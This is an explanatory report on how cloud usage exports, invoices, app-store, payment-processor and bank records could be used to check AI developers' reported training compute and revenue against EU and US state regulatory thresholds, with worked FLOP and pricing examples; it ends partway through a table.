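# Third-party payment records as a check on AI developers' compute and deployment claims

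## Developers' claims and the companies that hold records of them

Third-party payment records are the usage logs, invoices and account entries that cloud companies, resellers, payment processors and banks keep of their business with an AI developer. They matter for AI governance because developers publish figures that few outsiders can check, especially on how much computation went into training a model and how widely customers use it. A company that sold the developer computing or processed its customers' payments has separate records of the same events.

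Imagine a developer that announces two such figures. Its newest model took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its revenue run rate has reached $600 million. (The developer and its numbers are invented.)

Training is the process of adjusting a model's numerical parameters on a large body of data. FLOP counts the floating-point operations this takes, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication; FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Developers train on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that suit this arithmetic, and a cloud company usually bills for them by the accelerator-hour: one chip, available to one customer for one hour. A developer that rents 20,000 chips for 104 days has about 50 million accelerator-hours. Suppose that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and that the training run achieved 40 percent of it, a share known as the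 utilization. The announced total then follows:

50,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The run rate is a claim about deployment scale, or how much customers use the model. Each use requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, and some customers pay for it. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a year, so $50 million of sales in December becomes $600 million. If the company's monthly sales rose in even steps from $10 million in January to $50 million in December, its actual revenue for the year was $360 million.

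The company that rented chips to the developer could confirm how many hours it billed, but not necessarily which of those hours went into a particular model. Possibly nobody outside the developer knows its total revenue, because some customers pay by card, some pay through an app store or a cloud company that resells the model, and large firms may pay by bank transfer.

### Why the figures matter in law

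Several laws use numbers of this kind to decide which developers they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act classes such a model as one with systemic risk, and its provider takes on further obligations. The article has applied since 2 August 2025 (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Article 51*). The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, and it can change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged a change, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

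Three American states set the compute threshold ten times higher and add a revenue threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later training through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" has heavier duties and is defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

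New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026). The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers need not publish a safety framework or hire a yearly outside auditor until 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in the three state laws "materially identical".

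The imagined developer is therefore seven times over the European compute threshold and a little below the American one. Even if its model had crossed 10^26, the developer would not count as "large" in any of the three states, because the statutes use calendar-year revenue, which was $360 million, rather than its run rate of $600 million.

New York's first version of the law defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in all, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A cloud provider could have compared its own bills with the $100 million threshold almost directly, though the $5 million threshold would still have required someone to assign the spending to a particular model. The amended law uses computing operations and revenue instead. Bills can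 still serve as evidence of the operations, but only after a conversion like the one above, which requires an assumption about utilization.

None of the three states requires developers to publish the figures that determine whether its law covers them. Each requires a transparency report with details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to submit a filing that identifies the company, its addresses, main owners and contact persons, and the Illinois filing is much the same. The agencies in both states are allowed to ask for more, so they could add compute or revenue to the form. The acts also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's safety framework, but this prohibition does not clearly cover a false FLOP total.

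California has at least recognized the difficulty. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider their "external verifiability". The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives the aim as "definitions that are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, also lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods so that developers' technical documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable".

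When a company fine-tunes a model that someone else trained, it is unclear whether the original training counts towards the company's total under the state thresholds. Lawfare raises this question with the example of Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen extensively. If the original training does count, a checker would also need records from whoever supplied the original developer, because the fine-tuner's own cloud bill covers only the last and probably smallest part of the computation.

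Few companies are near the American threshold of 10^26 operations yet. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed it, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, borderline cases will become common within a few years, and a developer slightly below the threshold will have a reason to keep its reported figure below it. With run rates and user numbers, developers are probably more tempted to overstate, since investors and customers like large figures.

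### Who else keeps a record

Many AI developers rent computing, so other companies hold records of it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) attribute the renting to economies of scale and the large upfront cost of building a data centre for advanced AI, which houses tens of thousands of accelerators. A second source is useful because, they write, governments see frontier development largely through companies' own reports, which "may not always be reliable" as the incentives to obscure results grow.

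The companies that hold relevant records fall into six groups.

| Record holder | What it does for the developer | Claim its records bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Rents out accelerators and meters their use | Accelerator-hours, and through them training and inference compute |
| Data-centre or chip lessor | Leases space, power or hardware, often for years | The most computing the developer could have run on the leased equipment |
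| Cloud marketplace | Resells access to the developer's models | Usage and revenue through that marketplace |
| App store | Distributes the app and sells subscriptions | Downloads, paying subscribers and revenue from phones |
| Payment processor | Collects card payments from direct customers | Paying customers and revenue from direct sales |
| Bank | Receives and sends the developer's money | Cash received, and cash paid to computing suppliers |

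A large cloud company can appear in this table twice because it can both rent chips to a developer and resell that developer's model. It can also be a partner with a stake in the outcome. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's collaboration with Microsoft and Anthropic's association with Amazon and Google. Some developers run their own data centres, so the only outsiders with relevant records may be a landlord, a chip supplier and a bank.

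Payment records are least useful for checking user numbers, because people who use a chatbot for free leave no record with a payment processor or bank. App-store download counts include some of these people, but not everyone who downloads an app uses it regularly, and the counts miss people who use the service only in a web browser. When a developer claims hundreds of millions of users, payment records provide evidence about those who pay and little about the rest.

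The companies that hold the records have few duties to report them, because the state laws place their reporting requirements on developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only hosts or licenses other people's models is not a frontier developer under the New York act. The act does cover a cloud provider that trains its own frontier model, but because it is a developer, not because it keeps a customer's bills.

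### Confirming, bounding and contradicting a figure

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification in general terms as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Payment records can provide much stronger evidence about some claims than about others.

A record confirms a figure when the two agree and the record covers everything the figure covers. If the imagined developer says it rented 50 million accelerator-hours from one provider, and the provider's metering records show 50 million, the records confirm the hours. They do not yet confirm the FLOP claim, which also depends on the 40 percent utilization that only the developer has reported.

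More often, a record only sets an upper limit on the figure. If the same chips had run at peak speed for all of those hours, they would have performed 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The developer cannot have done more than that on this provider's machines, whatever utilization it claims. This limit is above the 10^26 operations used in the American thresholds, so the record alone can't show whether the run crossed the line, which would have required a utilization of about 56 percent. If the record showed 25 million hours, the limit would drop to 9 × 10^25, and the run could not have crossed the line unless the developer had another source of computing.

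A record contradicts a figure when they cannot both be true. If the provider had metered only 10 million hours, those hours could have supplied at most 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, half of what the developer announced. Even then, the developer could answer that the rest of the run took place elsewhere, and one provider's records would not be enough to disprove that.

Understated compute is harder to catch than overstated compute, and a developer near a legal threshold has reason to understate. Suppose the provider's records show 150 million accelerator-hours and the developer attributes 50 million to training. The records don't contradict the developer's claim, because the other 100 million may have gone to inference or to experiments that never became a product. To check the claim, the provider would have to tell what kind of work the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably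 develop ways to do this from billing information and basic technical data on hardware use, without reading the customer's code. They think more detailed questions, such as what data went into the training, can't be answered without direct access to code and data.

Revenue is different because sales through separate channels add up, so any one channel's records establish a minimum for the total. If a payment processor passed on $550 million of customers' money to a developer in a calendar year, after refunds and taxes, it could contradict the developer's claim to have earned less than $500 million that year, even without information from app stores or cloud marketplaces. Confirming that a company earned less than $500 million would require records from every channel and every affiliate.

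The available sources describe only proposals for using such records in this way. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should verify their customers' activities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an international model, "currently under discussion", in which a developer would give notice of a large training run and the compute provider would verify the notice before granting access. The Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside verification, and that outsiders could verify, now or soon, the amount of computing and how it is divided between training and inference. The methods it lists are audits by people, software audit trails, hardware mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers. It does not list invoices and bank entries separately, though an auditor could ask to see them.

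## What cloud invoices and payment records contain

The imagined developer's rental of 20,000 chips comes to 14.4 million accelerator-hours over a 30-day month. The record of that month gets shorter at each step from usage to payment. The provider's usage log may have more than a million rows and the invoice a few lines, while the provider's bank has one entry.

If each machine holds eight chips, the provider assigns 2,500 machines to the developer's account. The provider's systems record which machines these are, when the developer gained access to each, and how the network connects them. Heim and colleagues say the network layout helps show whether two machines could have taken part in the same parallel task, such as one training run. Very little of this appears on the bill, which may give a region but not the network layout.

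The provider next logs how long each machine stays assigned to the account, and computes the invoice from this metering record. The record's level of detail depends on the contract. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill on-demand machines in units ranging from a second to an hour, and reserved machines in units ranging from a day to several months. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a group of machines, and sometimes charge for it. Heavy traffic to another site during a training run could be a sign that machines elsewhere were taking part.

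When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, no major provider had published exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage. They infer that providers must have accurate internal records, since without them providers could not bill correctly or keep their equipment running. The best public evidence of what those records contain is therefore the file that providers give their customers.

### Rows in a usage export

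Cloud customers can usually download a usage export, a file with one row for each charge. Many providers now offer it in a common format defined by the FinOps Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (FOCUS, 2026). (FinOps means managing what a company spends on cloud services.) AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent all support the format, according to the foundation's *FOCUS Specification* page. Version 1.4, from June 2026, has 123 columns. The foundation's *Columns* list assigns 65 of them to cost and usage, and the rest describe invoices, billing periods and long-term contracts.

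Nebius' *FOCUS fields* documents the export of one company that rents out AI hardware. It has 54 fields, and these bear most directly on computing:

| Content of the row | Field in the export | Can it be blank? |
|---|---|---|
| Account that pays | `BillingAccountId` | No |
| Start and end of the charge period | `ChargePeriodStart`, `ChargePeriodEnd` | No |
| Kind of resource, such as a rented machine or a disk | `ResourceType` | Yes |
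| The particular machine or disk | `ResourceId` | Yes |
| Region | `RegionId` | Yes |
| Item on the price list | `SkuId` | Yes |
| Metered quantity and its unit | `ConsumedQuantity`, `ConsumedUnit` | Yes |
| Cost at the published price | `ListCost` | No |
| Cost at the negotiated price | `ContractedCost` | No |
| Cost that goes on the invoice | `BilledCost` | No |

In *FinOps efficiency for AI workloads with FOCUS-compliant billing data*, Nebius promises hourly billing detail for each virtual machine. If each of the developer's 2,500 machines produced one row an hour, the file for the month would have 1.8 million rows. If a provider exported daily totals for each machine instead, the file would have 75,000. Either file would show whether the developer used all its machines from the first day or added them gradually, which a monthly total would not show.

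The account, dates and costs in the table are always required, while every field that may be blank describes the computing. Blanks are allowed because some entries, such as tax charges and credits, have no machine or region. But a record can therefore follow the format and still omit some technical details, even though it must include the financial ones.

The Nebius export also lacks a dedicated field for the chip. `ResourceType` can have the value `computeinstance`, which means a rented machine of some kind. To learn which accelerator the machine contained, a checker would probably have to look up its SKU (the provider's code for an item on its price list) or read the row's description. Nebius says in its announcement that its additions to the format give a more accurate view of GPU usage, but the five additional fields in the documentation identify projects, free trials, contract prices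 and discounts.

A few fields contain whatever the customer chose to write. Under FOCUS, customers can tag their resources to divide costs among teams or products, and they can split one billing account into several sub-accounts. A developer could label 1,000 machines "inference" and the other 1,500 "training". The provider's export would reproduce these labels, but they are no stronger evidence than the developer's own report.

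Providers that run shared clusters can also divide a machine's cost among the tasks that used it. Since version 1.3, FOCUS has had columns for how the provider divided the cost and what share each task received. This is about as finely as a bill separates work, but it does not show whether a task was training.

Exports in this format distinguish between used and unused portions of the capacity a customer has committed to pay for. If the developer reserved 20,000 chips and started only 15,000, the provider could mark the remaining 5,000 as unused. If it started all 20,000 but left 5,000 idle, the bill would normally list all of them as used, because the provider meters access to the machines rather than chip activity.

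### From prices to a bank transfer

Once the provider has the quantities, it applies prices and discounts to them, a step the industry calls rating. Suppose the published price is $3 per accelerator-hour and the developer has negotiated $2. The month's 14.4 million hours have a list cost of $43.2 million and a contracted cost of $28.8 million. A detailed export keeps both figures along with the quantity, so a checker can work backwards from the money to the hours. A checker who has only the $28.8 million figure would need to know the discount to do this, and large customers' discounts are usually confidential.

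When a developer prepays, the payment and the computing can fall in different periods. FOCUS therefore records both billed cost, which is the amount invoiced in a period, and effective cost, which is the amount that belongs to the computing in that period. If the developer paid in June for three equal months of the same rental, its billed cost would be $86.4 million in June and nothing in July or August, but its effective cost would be $28.8 million in each month. A checker who had only the billed costs would place all three months of computing in June. The two totals must agree over the life of the prepayment, a rule that *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026) describes as new in that version.

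When resellers are involved, a developer may rent from one company, run on a second company's machines, and receive the invoice from a third. FOCUS has separate columns for all three. When the company that generates the usage data isn't the one that issues the invoice, its rows have a billed cost of zero even though the customer is paying someone for the service. Two companies can also hold records of the same hours, so adding their files together would count those hours twice.

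An invoice contains less detail than the usage data behind it. Alpay and Cowsert write that usage data helps to answer "what did we use?" but not "what's on the invoice?", and version 1.4 added a separate set of columns for invoices to close the gap. These include the amount, issue date, due date, payment terms and purchase order number. No column is dedicated to a resource, a region or a quantity of usage. A free-text description often summarizes the service, resource or period, according to the FinOps Foundation's *Invoice Detail Description*, so an invoice might mention a type of chip, but only if the provider chose to include it.

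The FinOps Foundation's *Examples* show how little detail an invoice can contain. One sample invoice from a fictional supplier has three lines, for $450.00, $1,000.00 and $128.63, all due within 30 days under the same purchase order. In another example, the customer uses a service priced in US dollars but pays in Australian dollars, so matching the payment to the usage data would require an exchange rate.

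A checker can recover the detail behind an invoice line if the provider has kept the link between them. FOCUS 1.4 has an identifier for this, which the FinOps Foundation's *Invoice Detail ID* page describes as a way to match invoice lines to individual charges. Nebius follows the older version 1.2, and its documented fields include no invoice number, so a checker would have to match a Nebius export to an invoice by account, billing period and total.

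Invoice and usage totals may not match at first, because an invoice can include support fees, staff training and purchases from other sellers that no meter recorded. The FinOps Foundation's *Invoice Handling* rules require a provider's data to represent such charges, but Alpay and Cowsert note that usage data typically leaves out tax. An export downloaded in early July may also be missing some of June's data, and providers correct earlier months after closing them. FOCUS marks these corrections, and since version 1.3 it has required providers to state when they last updated a file and whether it is complete, as the FinOps Foundation's *What is FOCUS?* explains.

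If storage, data transfer and support add $1.2 million, the developer's June invoice comes to $30 million before tax. The provider issues it on 3 July with 30 days to pay, and the money arrives on 2 August. The bank's record of the transfer shows the two companies' names and accounts, the amount, the currency, the date and perhaps an invoice number in the reference line. It omits the machines, the hours, the discount and the month of use. From the bank record alone, nobody could tell whether the $30 million had bought 10 million accelerator-hours at $3, 15 million at $2, or something other than computing. A developer might also settle several invoices with one transfer, or pay part of a bill with credits that never pass through a bank.

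### What a customer could falsify

Cloud providers hold more data about their customers than they put on invoices. Heim and colleagues sort this data into five categories and judge whether providers already collect each one and how a customer might falsify or evade it. They base their judgments on conversations with providers, public information and the privacy policies of large and small companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Lambda. In the table, a node is a single machine and a cluster is a group of machines that can work together.

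| Category | Examples | Already collected? | What a customer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Falsify much of it to avoid identification |
| Billing-related technical information | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Alter it only with extreme difficulty, if at all |
| Cluster-level technical information | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to monitor and maintain the service | Change the workload to avoid some checks, probably at a cost in performance |
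| Node-level technical information | Activity of the accelerator's cores, use of its memory bandwidth | By some providers | The same, again probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload-level technical information | Code, data, training settings | No; providers by design cannot typically inspect it | Keep it private by default |

Billing-related technical information is the most reliable kind. Heim and colleagues call it "highly difficult or impossible" for customers to alter, likely because the provider measures usage itself and depends on those measurements for revenue. In an earlier submission to the US Department of Commerce, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) point out that providers already track each customer's computing use for billing, so a government that wanted such figures would not be asking for a new kind of surveillance.

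The judgement covers tampering by the customer, but not a provider that makes mistakes or helps the developer to mislead. The customer's name is much easier to fake than the hours. If the account belonged to a shell company, a metering record could show the correct total of 14.4 million accelerator-hours under the wrong name.

Cluster- and node-level data can supply information missing from the bill. A provider that measures the activity of the accelerators' cores could check the developer's reported utilization of 40 percent, and power readings would give a rougher indication. However, someone checking a training run two years later may find all the invoices but no chip measurements. Heim and colleagues say that providers have different retention policies for different kinds of record, depending on their sensitivity and their legal or business use.

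Heim and colleagues used these categories to examine what providers could do for regulators. They gathered their evidence in 2023 and early 2024, so some providers may collect more data now. The order of the categories is less likely to have changed, because it depends on who controls each kind of data.

### Records of the developer's own sales

On the revenue side, the fields vary from company to company, but the usual contents are as follows.

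| Record | What it usually shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Amount, currency, date, merchant's name and line of business, the bank that issued the card | The model and the amount of use |
| Processor payout | The sum of many card payments, less refunds, disputed charges and fees | The separate sales, which the processor keeps in its own ledger |
| App-store statement | Units sold and revenue by subscription and country, the store's commission | Who the buyers are and how much they use the app |
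| Cloud marketplace statement | Product, period, sales and the marketplace's fee, often by customer | The hardware that served the customers |
| Bank transfer | Payer, payee, amount, currency, date, reference | What the money bought |

As with computing, some payment records are less detailed than others. If 100,000 people each pay the developer $20 by card in one month, the processor might refund $40,000 of the $2 million, keep $60,000 in fees and pay out $1.9 million. The processor's ledger lists all 100,000 payments, but the developer's bank records show only a $1.9 million deposit from the processor, which could also have come from 10,000 customers who each paid ten times as much. Counting subscribers therefore requires the ledger, and calculating gross sales requires knowing what the processor deducted.

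Banks, card networks and processors keep settlement records to show that a sum passed between two parties. These records have no standard field for an AI model, a chip or a token count. (Developers measure and price much of their models' use in tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of one.) Some business card payments do carry a list of the items bought, and a processor's ledger may include the name of a subscription plan, but the seller supplies both. A plan also commonly gives access to several models, so its name does not show which one the customer used.

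Cloud companies that resell a developer's models can have much better data, because they may meter use as well as collect payment. The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS for AI* page gives an example charge for 1,000,000 input tokens. The export lists the quantity and unit in separate columns, and the price-list code identifies the model. Several public clouds already report AI services this way. If the cloud company runs the model on its own machines and counts the tokens itself, its record is a separate measurement of the developer's deployment, at least for customers who buy through that cloud.

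Billing records are weaker evidence when a developer sells tokens directly, because the developer measures the usage and its business customers receive files that repeat its count. Files from many customers would all depend on that same count, unless the customers had logged their own requests and compared their logs with the files. The FinOps Foundation also describes tokens as meters "not tied to hardware". A chip-hour on a bill refers to a physical machine that someone could in principle count, whereas the computing behind a million tokens depends on the model and how efficiently the developer runs it.

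For claims about computing, the metering record is the main evidence, and the settlement record plays a smaller part. If the provider's bank received $30 million from the developer on 2 August, with the June invoice number as the reference, a checker has good reason to think that the invoice was genuine and that the developer paid it. A provider that invented 14.4 million accelerator-hours to support a developer's claim would have to explain where the money came from, or why there was none. But the bank entry would look the same if the provider had overstated the hours and charged less for each.

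## Estimating training compute from a cloud bill

The imagined developer's FLOP total came from multiplying four quantities, and the same formula works for any cloud bill that gives the hours:

FLOP = number of accelerators × active seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The provider's metering record shows how many chips the developer used and for how long, and the chip's manufacturer publishes its peak speed. Utilization, the fraction of that peak the chips achieved, is the hardest to find because it depends on the developer's software and on how smoothly the cluster ran.

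Heim and colleagues distinguish theoretical estimates from empirical ones. For a theoretical estimate, the provider uses the machines it allocated to the customer and an assumption about how fast they ran. For an empirical estimate, it measures what the hardware did, for example by reading chip counters that record executed instructions or by tracking how much data moved in and out of the chips' memory. Power readings also help, though a chip's power consumption doesn't rise in proportion to the arithmetic it performs.

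An invoice can support only a theoretical estimate of training compute, but regulators usually lack even that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists audits of the capacity that cloud providers allocate to customers as a method that nobody yet uses to enforce export controls.

Empirical estimates can be too high if they rely on the "GPU utilization" figure in common monitoring tools, which measures the share of time the chip was active. A chip can show 100 percent on this measure while performing arithmetic at a third of its peak speed, so a checker who puts the figure into the formula would get three times the true total.

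### When the hours are known

Suppose a bill lists 100 million hours on the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that many developers have used for training. Nvidia gives its peak as about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 16 bits of memory. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30 percent utilization the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and at 50 percent it is 1.8 × 10^26. If all the hours went into one model, its training compute exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 unless utilization was below 28 percent.

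No large training run gets close to 100 percent utilization. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) collects some of the reasons from earlier research: every training step waits for the slowest of thousands of chips, and overheating chips and congested network links can cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. If a developer quotes utilization from a few good hours, the figure may therefore be higher than the average for the whole run.

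In an example that uses 34 percent utilization, Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. That is about 130 million accelerator-hours. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 operations, over 50 percent more than their figure.

The difference comes from the assumed peak, which they don't state. Their numbers produce 10^26 only if each chip peaks at about 630 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia sells a slower H100, on a card for ordinary servers, with a peak of about 756 trillion, but even that would give 1.2 × 10^26. They may also have rounded generously or allowed for downtime. The choice would matter if a regulator used their example to decide which customers to examine, because with the higher peak, about 38,000 H100s could reach 10^26 in the same 90 days.

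They also recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. A developer could start training a model with one provider and continue with another, so that neither provider's total reaches the threshold, but each provider would still see a customer computing at the rate of a very large training run.

### The effect of precision and mixed chips

The H100 can perform 8-bit arithmetic at a peak of roughly 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, about twice its 16-bit peak, and developers can use the lower precision for much of a training run. California's definition covers both integer and floating-point operations and does not mention precision, so an 8-bit operation appears to count as much as a 16-bit one.

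If the developer had done everything in 8 bits at the same utilization, the 100 million hours would come to between 2.1 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The real increase is probably smaller, since developers usually keep some of the arithmetic at higher precision and may achieve a smaller share of the faster peak. But the bill doesn't show precision, so a checker who wants a firm upper limit has to assume 8-bit arithmetic throughout, which doubles the limit to 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia also advertises peaks twice as high again for "sparse" calculations, where the chip skips some multiplications by zero. These peaks rarely apply to training, but a checker could easily copy one from the data sheet by mistake.

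When a bill covers several types of chip, the checker has to apply the formula to each type and add the results. Suppose that 60 million of the 100 million hours were on the H100 and 40 million were on the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization the total would be 1.0 × 10^26, but a checker who assumed every chip was an H100 would get 1.4 × 10^26. Mistaking newer B200s for H100s would cause a larger error in the other direction. The B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so 100 million B200-hours provide about 2.3 times as much computing as the same number of H100-hours.

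### When only the sum is known

A bank entry or a one-line invoice may show only that the developer paid $250 million. To estimate training compute from that, the checker first has to guess the hourly price. The developer would have bought 62.5 million H100-hours at $4 an hour, or 125 million at $2. With the same range of utilization, the estimate runs from 0.7 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the checker can't tell whether the developer used more than 10^26 FLOP.

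| What the checker knows | H100-hours | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, and a measured utilization of 40% | 100 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Hours only | 100 million | 1.1 to 1.8 × 10^26 |
| $250 million, with 16-bit arithmetic | 62.5 to 125 million | 0.7 to 2.2 × 10^26 |
| $250 million, with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic | 62.5 to 125 million | 0.7 to 4.5 × 10^26 |

All four estimates could describe the same rental at $2.50 an hour. They assume that the developer used every hour it paid for and had no other chips.

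GPU rental prices have risen in 2026. According to figures from the price tracker Silicon Data, cited by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 by August. The price of a B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

Another tracker, Ornn Data, recorded a fall before the rise. According to iXBT's later article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), the H100's price dropped to about 23 percent below its January level in the first quarter and was 54 percent above that level by October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise at 35 percent, although both outlets took their figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which cited Ornn. The firm also compared current prices with what steady depreciation would predict, and one of the outlets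 may have confused the two comparisons.

If the January price was $2 an hour, the low point was about $1.54 and the October price was between $2.70 and $3.08. The $250 million would have bought about 160 million hours at the low point and 81 to 93 million in October. A checker who knows the total but not when the developer agreed to the price could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

The date of payment doesn't establish the hourly price, because large customers often fix their prices for years. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years now pay less than the current market rate. If a developer had locked in $2 an hour and the checker assumed $3, the checker would estimate 83 million hours instead of 125 million. Such an underestimate is more serious than an overestimate when the question is whether a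 model crossed a compute threshold.

Chinese rental prices also don't follow a chip's arithmetic speed. In Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, a provider in east China asks 84,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip H100 machine on a five-year contract, or 14.58 yuan per accelerator-hour. A one-year lease elsewhere in the country was 87,000 yuan a month, so the length of the contract made little difference. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* lists a five-year offer for the H200 at 22.92 yuan per accelerator-hour. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, and customers pay extra for its larger and faster memory. At full speed, a developer would get about 36 percent fewer operations per yuan from H200s than from H100s, and about 32 percent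 fewer from A100s, which rent for an average of 6.77 yuan an hour.

For some pairs of chips, the difference in price roughly matches the difference in speed. A B200 rents for nearly twice as much as an H100 and has a little over twice the peak speed, so a checker who confuses the two is off by about 20 percent when working from a sum of money and by 130 percent when working from hours. Knowing the hours is better overall, but only if the record also identifies the chip.

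The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the bill for each legal threshold. At 40 percent utilization and $3 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours and cost about $210 million. Reaching the European threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, costs about $21 million. The European Commission also uses 10^23 operations as a criterion for whether a model is "general-purpose", which cost only about $210,000. Many companies have cloud bills of that size for reasons unrelated to training, so a bill is little help in finding developers near the lowest threshold.

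### What counts as training compute

The estimates so far cover the operations that the chips performed. How many of those operations count as a model's training compute depends on the definition, which can change the total by more than the uncertainty in utilization does.

Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model processes data, and a backward pass, which uses intermediate results from the forward pass to work out how to change each parameter. Storing all of these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator that claims a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation.

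There are two measures of utilization for this reason. Hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips performed. Model FLOP utilization counts only those the model's design requires, and Scher and Thiergart note that calculating it requires knowing how many tokens the developer processed, which an outsider may not know. The imagined developer from earlier reported 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. If it meant model utilization and recomputed as much as in Scher and Thiergart's example, its chips performed 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. If it meant hardware utilization, with the same amount of recomputation, its chips performed 7.2 × 10^25 operations, of which the model's design required 4.8 × 10^25.

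This gap also makes evasion easier. Scher and Thiergart use "compute accounting" differently from Heim and colleagues, to mean that an operator shows that the declared uses of its chips add up to nearly all their capacity, leaving too little for a forbidden training run. If nobody can check how much recomputation took place, the operator could describe other work as recomputation.

Developers also do a lot of computing outside the final training run. They test designs on small models, abandon runs that go badly, and train several versions of a model before choosing one. They use existing models to write synthetic training data, and may train a powerful "teacher" model so that a cheaper one can learn from its outputs, a technique called distillation.

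*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that regulators should count nearly all of this, because developers could otherwise move work into whatever category the rules leave out. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 learned through distillation.

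They would allow two exemptions. A developer would not have to count the compute used to produce models and data that others have released openly, because it often can't find out how much was used and because anyone can use them. To stop companies from releasing half-finished models to exclude their compute, regulators could still count the compute for anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. Developers could also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if they can justify the claim to an auditor. Without this exemption, safety work would bring a developer closer to the threshold.

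The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large technology companies, published guidance on measuring training compute in May 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum would count only end-to-end training, leave out recomputation and discarded branches, and let the calculation vary with the context. Casper and colleagues consider these rules loopholes. Both they and the Forum accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.

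Suppose the imagined developer's provider metered 150 million hours, of which 55 million went to serving customers. The other 95 million might divide as follows, assuming 40 percent hardware utilization throughout.

| Activity | Hours | FLOP | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, as they describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
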